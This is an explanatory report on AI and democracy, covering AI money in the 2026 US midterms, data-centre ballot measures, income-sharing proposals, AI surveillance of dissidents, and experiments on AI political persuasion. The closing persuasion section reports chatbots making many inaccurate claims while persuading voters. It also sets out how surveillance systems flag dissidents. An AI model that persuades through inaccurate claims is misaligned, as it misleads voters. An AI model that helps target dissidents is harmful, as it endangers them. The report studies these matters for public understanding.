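This is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment within two or three years. It offers less reassurance that governments will keep up with AI, because parliaments and ministries also change slowly. If a hospital takes ten years to reorganise around AI, the government has ten years to prepare, but this helps only if it uses the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call society's resilience to AI risks the most neglected defence.

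Slow adoption also does little to protect Boix's second condition. Investors who expect future profits can make the owners of AI companies enormously rich long before most offices change how they work. Those owners may therefore have the money to influence politics years before the job losses that would make voters demand a response.

### Using AI to check claims, organise and deliberate

AI could also help citizens hold governments to account. A resident who objects to a new motorway could ask a model to explain a 900-page planning document, check the minister's figures against the official ones and draft a formal objection. Companies already pay people to do this work, so cheap AI should be most helpful to those who could not afford to.

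Some experimental evidence supports the hope that AI can help people get facts right. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue for accurate conclusions, and someone else could tell it to argue for false ones.

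Deliberation is harder than correcting errors, because people may agree on the facts and still want different things. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the ones likely to win the widest support. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members were less divided afterwards.

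The AI did only modestly better than the 50% expected from an even contest, and its human competitors were ordinary participants with no professional training in mediation. Its more important advantage is that it can mediate for thousands of groups at once. But these discussions had no consequences, and a government could host any number of them and ignore the results.

Taiwan went further in 2024, when its digital ministry recruited about 450 citizens by text message to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. AI helped summarise the discussions. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the participants largely agreed that platforms should verify their advertisers' identities, and within months parliament passed a law requiring this. This was an easy case because few people defend fraudulent advertisements, and taxing AI companies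 would be harder.

The evidence on organising is weaker still. Digital tools have made it much easier to call a demonstration, but Boix notes that researchers had found little evidence that these tools helped opposition movements turn dictatorships into democracies. The benefits should be larger in an established democracy, where organising is legal.

AI can also take the place of citizens in politics. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay, Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn that attempts to replace political communication with AI may erode representation. If AI writes voters' letters and also answers them for the legislator, both sides save time, but the legislator learns little about what voters will punish at the next election, and re-equilibration depends on politicians knowing this.

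### Can AI money capture politicians?

Rich Americans' share of campaign money was rising well before the AI boom. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of households gave between 10% and 15% of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Their donations once roughly matched those of trade unions, but were four times as large as the unions' by 2012. Boix worries that AI's owners could use their growing wealth to drown out the majority, or to obtain laws that keep competitors out.

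Jackson and Woolley warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. Such a country could still hold free elections and change its government regularly, and its score for clean elections might stay the same, but its laws would keep favouring the same people. They recommend that policymakers rely less on the views of people in the AI industry.

How concentrated AI wealth will become is uncertain. In early 2021, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were each worth 15 to 40 times as much as General Motors at its peak. But Boix questions the common claim that automation must put nearly all wealth in a few hands. If AI becomes cheap enough for small firms to run their own automated workshops, ownership could spread.

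#### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI groups first spent heavily on a general election in the American midterms of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives $72.3 million.

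AI money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. By Gage's count, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that favour stronger regulation spent $44.4 million.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
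| Public First | The AI company Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for one seat in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who opposed regulation.

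After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The candidate Leading the Future spent the most to support in such a race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, with counts ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

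These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can already buy the Congress they want, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because it is hard to judge the effect of money from one election in a good or bad year for a party. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of that wave. Public First's record follows party lines closely, which suggests that its money often mattered less than the candidate's party. The cryptocurrency industry had a similar experience. Its main super PAC took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. In 2026 Brown won even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes.

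Donors can also gain influence without changing an election result. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how these groups give fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' success rate. Lists of wins and losses also miss legislators who drop a bill because they fear a hostile advertising campaign. Defeats like those of 2026 should reduce that fear, at least for a while.

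The sums could also grow enormously. The $79 million was about 0.01% of the 2021 value of the least valuable of Boix's four technology companies. Elon Musk alone spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), and got almost nothing for it. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

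The split between the two main networks gives voters some protection, since neither can stay quiet about the other. But rich people from the AI industry finance both, and although these donors disagree about safety rules, they might agree about taxes on AI profits.

### Data centres as a test of responsiveness

On the same day in November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that voters sided against data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. A community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

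Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes how opposition to data centres spread over roughly a year and reached Democratic platforms at every level in Texas. The party's candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, called for a halt to new data centres, and its Senate candidate, James Talarico, wanted to end a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. Both won. PBS News (2026) reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

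This is how re-equilibration should begin, and it happened quickly. It also revealed leverage that does not depend on anyone's job. AI needs land, electricity and water, and local governments have some control over all three. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. This leverage is limited because companies can build elsewhere. The journalist Casey Newton, as reported by Newsroom America, thinks they could move to other states, other countries or eventually space.

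The votes are much weaker evidence about whether democracies will respond to lost jobs. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over electricity bills and pollution. These harms are local and visible, and a town can prevent them by refusing a permit, but it cannot restore accountants' careers by a vote. The 41 places were also not typical, since opponents generally had to be organised to get a measure onto the ballot. A few of the questions were only advisory. A referendum also shows what voters want, but not whether politicians would have done it unprompted.

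Another limit may be that politicians have little reason to change a policy if supporters who dislike it will vote for them anyway. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby, and most of those who did still voted Republican. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, although The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI.

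National policy has not changed yet. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump could veto it. The precedent Newton cites is discouraging, since anger at social media after the 2016 election never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation. Even if Hashim is right, a law on model safety would not help people whose work has lost its value.

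### How quickly have democracies responded before?

Britain's response to industrialisation took more than a century. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. State pensions began in 1909 and compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911. But few workers could vote for most of that time, so the 25 years from 1884, when most working men had the vote, to the first pensions are a fairer measure of how fast elections work.

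Democracies have also acted much faster. Americans voted a president out of office three years after the 1929 crash, and Congress created Social Security in 1935. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19.

Boix's own account of the slow response since the 1980s is awkward for his theory. As secure jobs disappeared, trust in government fell, but political elites did little and disaffected people stopped voting. In the 2000s, new politicians won them over by promising to undo globalisation. This happened in rich, stable democracies with regular elections, and the eventual response to people's grievances came partly from the parties that re-equilibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

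Governments seem to act quickly when a shock is sudden, visible and hits nearly everyone, and slowly when it spreads over years and its victims can't easily show who harmed them. If so, Boix's condition, which covers shocks that are too abrupt, misses the danger of shocks that are too gradual. Firms that quietly stop hiring beginners are causing a gradual shock, and a wave of layoffs in a single year might do more to make Congress act.

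Twentieth-century history may also make governments look better at handling economic shocks than they were. Inequality in North Atlantic economies fell from a Gini coefficient of about 50 in the late nineteenth century to about 30 in the middle decades of the twentieth. Boix credits this mainly to assembly lines and mass production, which made semi-skilled workers more valuable. If he is right, democracies did not have to absorb the whole shock of industrialisation, because later technology raised demand for workers again. There is no guarantee that AI will also raise demand for workers.

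AI's abilities are changing faster than laws. Scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped in about 13 months, roughly half a term in the House of Representatives. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes governments in September as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. The effect on jobs depends on how fast employers adopt these systems, and the gap between adoption and politics is so far much smaller.

### Spreading the income from AI

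Many proposals would give citizens a direct share of AI's profits. The best known is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Boix objects that it might discourage work and education, that employers could respond by paying less, and that people with permanent jobs might turn against it. Successful welfare states insure everyone against risks they share, but many workers would see a basic income as a transfer to someone else. This last objection weakens as more people lose secure jobs.

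The bigger problem for political leverage is that a payment depends on the government's continuing goodwill. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Alaska is a democracy and the dividend is extremely popular there, but in 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut it to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. The state's supreme court upheld the decision.

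Boix prefers "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a sum at birth. They could spend the returns as adults but could not sell the capital. A tax on robots could pay for it. The idea goes back to Thomas Paine in the 1790s, and governments have tried small versions. Britain gave most children born between 2002 and 2011 at least £250 in a Child Trust Fund. A new government stopped the payments for later children but left existing accounts alone, which is weak evidence that politicians find it harder to take back property than to cancel promised payments.

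Government-funded investment accounts would have to be far larger than today's to replace wages. A 2025 law gives American children born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000. At a 4% return after inflation, it would be worth about $2,000 at age 18 and pay about $80 a year from then on. To pay $20,000 a year, each account would have to start with nearly $250,000. With about 3.6 million births a year, that would cost the United States around $890 billion annually, or roughly 3% of its economy. A country that AI had made much richer could afford this if it could tax the gains.

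Babies born in 2027 would receive nothing until 2045, and adults who lose their jobs before then would receive nothing at all. A faster version would have to include those adults, which would cost much more at the start. Citizens would gain some control over AI companies, as well as an income, if they voted the shares themselves. If a government fund voted on their behalf, the government would gain that control instead, putting it in a position more like that of an oil field's owner.

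Other reforms are meant to prevent capture itself. Boix favours competition policy to stop a few owners from entrenching themselves, and limits on corporate campaign donations. He also supports a scheme by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres, in which every citizen gets a fixed sum to give to candidates, while private donations go through a blind trust so that politicians cannot tell who sent them. Seattle has given its residents campaign vouchers worth $100 since 2017. Vouchers help candidates who lack wealthy donors, but they would not have stopped the super PACs of 2026, because the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of 2010 protects independent political spending.

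Boix would wait to introduce universal basic capital until AI has created a permanently unemployed class, if it ever does. Waiting makes economic sense, since a country with plenty of jobs does not need the policy. But if citizens' bargaining power comes partly from their work, they would be least able to insist on the policy after losing their jobs. Governments could instead set up small accounts now, with a rule that raises contributions as wages' share of national income falls. Politicians who later wanted to repeal the rule would face opposition from account holders.

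## AI surveillance and what rulers can know about their opponents

Elected politicians find out what people dislike by reading the press, watching protests and losing votes. Dictators who punish criticism lose most of this information, because frightened people keep their complaints to themselves. Some scholars think AI surveillance could give dictators the information they lack, while others expect it to give them false confidence. Elected leaders who want to entrench themselves can also buy these tools.

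### The dictator's information problem

A ruler cannot tell how many people in a cheering crowd are only pretending to be loyal and would join a revolt if it looked safe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this pretence "preference falsification". Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) mentions two ways authoritarian governments try to get around it: opinion polls whose results only officials may read, and petition systems. Governments can use both to learn what people think without revealing to them how many others agree.

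Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents must either repress people indiscriminately or spend money to placate them. In Xu's theory, radicals organise protests and moderates join them. If the police knew who the radicals were, they could detain them quietly and there would be no protests for moderates to join. Otherwise they can use force against whole crowds or neighbourhoods, but this enrages people who had done nothing, damages the economy and can split the regime's own elite. Most stable dictatorships without large resource incomes therefore spend money on things everyone can use, such as schools and clinics, which keeps moderates from joining protests.

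Cheap monitoring makes targeted repression easier, so Xu expects dictators who have it to arrest more opponents and spend less on everyone else. Citizens would then lose bargaining power even before machines replaced any workers, because rulers would still need their labour but would not have to spend as much to discourage dissent.

Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police watchlist bought a ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures (the level of government above the county) had finished this phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police,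 prosecutors and courts than Xu would otherwise have expected, depending on the statistical method.

A second phase added networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts. Each pilot area then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other areas, a large increase given that the average was only 0.13. The difference had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or the rest had learned to hide.

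The evidence that surveillance replaced welfare is less convincing. Welfare spending grew more slowly where the first phase finished early, but the camera pilots had no significant effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu, who treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming, estimates that the pilots lowered cotton harvests by about 12% and grain harvests by nearly 5%. But street cameras are unlikely to have made farmers grow less cotton, and the pilot areas may have been losing farmland to towns faster than other areas.

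### The "AI-tocracy" study of China

China's Golden Shield began mostly with databases and keyword searches. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and whether the companies that sell it become more innovative.

Their data on unrest came from a project that extracts events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To find the purchases, they searched 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019, and matched them to a list of 7,837 companies working on facial recognition. These companies won 28,023 contracts related to public security. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

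#### How they identified cause

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects protests but is outside police control. For example, on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city may keep protesters there at home. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day.

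Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, police purchases of AI in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. When the economists counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the increase was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

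#### The effect on later protest

The economists then examined if weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because there is too much footage for people to watch.

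AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, which is good evidence against the idea that well-run or technically advanced places simply have fewer protests. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new hires worked at desks.

The main weakness is that AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Police who invested in facial recognition may also have recruited informers or detained more activists, which the contracts would not show. The economists did check that differences in police hiring and in local leaders' chances of promotion could not explain the result. In their simplest model, the effect of AI on unrest falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it passes when they control for population. Censorship could also have affected the news reports, but the results were similar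 for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors find them.

Most of these events were local, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their study provides strong evidence that facial recognition helps police suppress everyday unrest, but much less evidence about whether the technology could stop a revolution.

#### The gains to the companies

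A company that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. The company also became roughly three times as likely to begin exporting. Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to government video for training its systems. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm.

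The economists use the word "AI-tocracy" for this cycle, in which spending on repression improves AI and makes further repression easier. This gives some support to von Knebel's worry that AI could erode democracies' advantage in innovation. However, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) reports that Martin Beraja does not see the study as contradicting research that links democracy to faster growth. Facial recognition is also unusual because a government that watches its people closely collects the data developers need. Dictatorships have no similar advantage in developing new medicines, for example.

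### Exports and what happened in the importing countries

The same economists also studied the international trade in surveillance AI. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 of them and American companies in 215. American sales went mostly to mature democracies, defined as countries scoring at least 7 on the Polity scale. Chinese sales were split about evenly between mature democracies and other countries.

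Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. They had not bought more of it in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies did not respond to unrest by buying more. Unrest also had no such effect on purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technologies. But purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments wanted better means of control in general.

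Elections also got worse in many of these countries. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline. A government that has decided to become more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of similar size, although that estimate is less certain, so a government's intentions may matter more than which country it buys from.

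Only one of the 21 countries that imported a lot of this AI in times of unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported little. But with so few cases, a gap this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five even if the imports made no difference.

### Learning from people who are afraid

AI can recognise a known dissident's face fairly easily, but finding dissidents unknown to the police is much harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that rulers will never be able to find them reliably across a whole population, partly because the systems have to learn from frightened people.

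*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that people who fear punishment say less of what they think, which leaves AI with less useful information to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the summary of an experiment in which he used Chinese data to test AI that censors posts. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they thought and a ruler would most need the system to work.

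Yang found that more data does not easily solve the problem, but that data from freer countries can help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests that governments could train censorship systems on posts from X or Facebook, where people discuss forbidden subjects openly. It expects the benefit to be limited, and points out that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors, so a system trained on last year's slang will miss newer terms.

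Officials also distort the data. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials under orders to keep the peace may hide signs of trouble, while those under orders to be vigilant may exaggerate them. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate their accuracy. The ruler then receives scores that look precise but are based on information that people at every level had reasons to falsify.

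### Searching for 1,000 organisers among 10 million people

Even good data would not prevent false alarms. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and the police have a system that flags 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be organisers. It would miss the other 100 organisers.

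The more sensitive the police make the system, the more organisers they catch and the more innocent people they harass over false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this trade-off can produce what they call "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens it. They argue that no amount of computing power can remove the trade-off, because organisers are rare.

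The arithmetic does depend on how good the system is, however. The table keeps the same country and varies the system.

| System | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| Wrongly flags 1%, with a second, independent check of the same accuracy | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

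A second check is probably the more realistic way to improve the results. If officers spent an hour on each of the roughly 100,000 names, the whole list would take about 56 officers one year, which most dictatorships could afford. A language model could read the same people's messages much faster. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a warning that language models could lower the cost of mass surveillance, including by automatically classifying political dissent.

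But the second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If organisers write in code and ordinary people make angry jokes about the president, both checks may miss the organisers and flag the people joking. The 90% figure is also probably too high, because the most capable organisers are the most likely to leave their phones at home.

The first system is useful to the police even without a second check. Only about one person in 10,000 is an organiser, but someone on the system's list is about 90 times as likely to be one as someone picked at random. The result depends on how the police use the list. Arresting 100,000 innocent people could start the uprising they were trying to prevent, but refusing them train tickets to the capital for a week might cause only grumbling.

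### Intimidation without accurate prediction

Surveillance can frighten people even if it works badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Prisoners would behave because they never knew when he was looking. Citizens who believe an algorithm monitors all their messages may likewise censor themselves.

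This weakens the false-alarm objection. In the example above, organisers who quit cut their risk of being flagged from 90% to the 1% that everyone else faces, even though most people on the police's list are innocent. Fear of punishment stops deterring people only if the authorities punish so arbitrarily that staying out of politics no longer protects them.

China came closer to that during the Covid pandemic. A phone app gave everyone a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a local banking scandal. That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government eased its Covid rules in December, while police detained or pressured some protesters.

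Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as a failure of control by algorithm. The case is a rather imperfect test, because the health codes were not designed to predict dissent and people were angry mainly about three years of lockdowns. Still, extensive surveillance did not prevent protests in many cities at once.

Iran is a more direct case. Its government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, so even with surveillance it still needed men who would fire on crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

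These cases are compatible with the AI-tocracy study. Police AI can make ordinary local protests less common without preventing rare national ones. It might even make national protests harder to predict, because governments learn from local protests where people are unhappy. A regime that suppresses local protests and frightens everyone else into silence may learn of widespread anger only when a sudden revolution begins. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers also cannot defuse rare but serious threats with temporary concessions. AI surveillance could therefore reduce unrest in most years while leaving dictatorships vulnerable to revolution.

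### Police and immigration agencies in democracies

Elected governments have less need for AI to find their opponents, because those opponents stand for office and write newspaper columns under their own names. But AI can make it cheaper to identify everyone at a demonstration, or to search official records for something to use against a critic.

American immigration agencies adopted several such tools in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a $30 million contract for software that helps the agency choose whom to deport. ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks a photograph of a face against government databases. The Department of Homeland Security listed the app in an inventory of its AI systems in January 2026.

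Most of the people ICE looks for are not political activists, but the State Department's use of AI was more political. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department was using AI to search foreign students' social-media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, in order to cancel their visas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the government's wider policy of arresting and deporting non-citizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

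Local police have large surveillance networks too. Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, and its customers can search one another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined the search logs and reported in November 2025 that more than 50 American agencies had run searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have been proper, since police also investigate crimes at protests.

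In Britain, police park vans with facial-recognition cameras in busy streets. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced only 10 false alerts. At that rate, scanning 10 million faces would produce about 33 false alerts. The system is this accurate because it looks for people already on a watchlist. Its political effect would depend on who chose the names, because an official could add a known protest organiser as easily as a burglar.

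#### Legal limits

In 2020, Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on its watchlists. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's cameras had identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the ruling sets a precedent for countries that remain under it.

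The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not cover national security. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. At the end of 2025, no federal law dealt specifically with police use of facial recognition, although some states and cities restricted it.

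Laws can also change after the public learns about surveillance. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme two years later. Xu contrasts this change with the steady growth of surveillance in dictatorships over the same period.

#### Does surveillance lead to backsliding?

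No published study appears to have shown that police use of AI caused backsliding in an established democracy. The closest statistical evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found no significant decline in election quality in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI in times of unrest. But their data end around 2020 and cover only elections, whereas backsliding often begins with the courts and the press. The study also leaves out systems that countries develop themselves, including most of the systems ICE uses.

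Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in detail, including Flock's cameras, the British vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found many of the same features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these to differ greatly. The shared features included police access to data that other parts of government had collected, and human checks that users ignored. They also found that responsibility can disappear when many organisations share a system. Six cases cannot show how often such systems harm democracy, but they suggest that democracies rely more on their courts and laws to prevent abuse than on the design of the technology.

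Venezuela shows what can happen when those protections fail. In 2004, several million people signed for a recall vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. His government obtained their names, put them into a simple program called Maisanta, and distributed it to government offices. Xu cites research finding that the earnings of people identified as Chávez's opponents later fell by 5%, and that they were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. Chávez's elected government needed no AI to identify these opponents because they had signed their names. Modern systems could let a similar government compile its own list from faces at a rally or cars parked nearby, including people who had never signed anything.

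## AI propaganda and its effect on voters

AI could help a government or a party with propaganda in four ways. These depend on different assumptions, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others, though people often discuss them as a single threat.

| Method | Example | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people | A chatbot argues for a candidate | Voters talk to it for long enough, the effect lasts until they vote, and rivals do not cancel it out |
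| Deceiving people with fabricated material | A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe | Voters see it and believe it, and it changes their choice before anyone corrects it |
| Flooding public debate | Thousands of AI accounts post about one subject | Platforms fail to remove the accounts, and the posts change what people notice or what they think others believe |
| Shaping what AI assistants say | A popular assistant avoids criticising the government | Many people get political information from it and have few other sources |

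### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by about 6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

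Votes may be harder to change than opinions on single issues. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the American experiment paired 2,306 citizens at random with a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

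These shifts are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, but the American ones are modest. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so a chatbot could probably tell them little that was new.

The models in the British experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many commentators had feared, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interacting with the AI either, which conflicts with the much larger British study.

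A model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained it than on its size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, while Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. After they trained a small, freely available model to pick its most persuasive replies, it was about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A few rich governments and campaigns are therefore unlikely to monopolize persuasive AI, but safeguards at the largest AI companies will not contain it.

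The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. But false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce more than 25 facts in a short conversation runs out of good ones.

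These errors can favour one side. In the elections study, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the truth (Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

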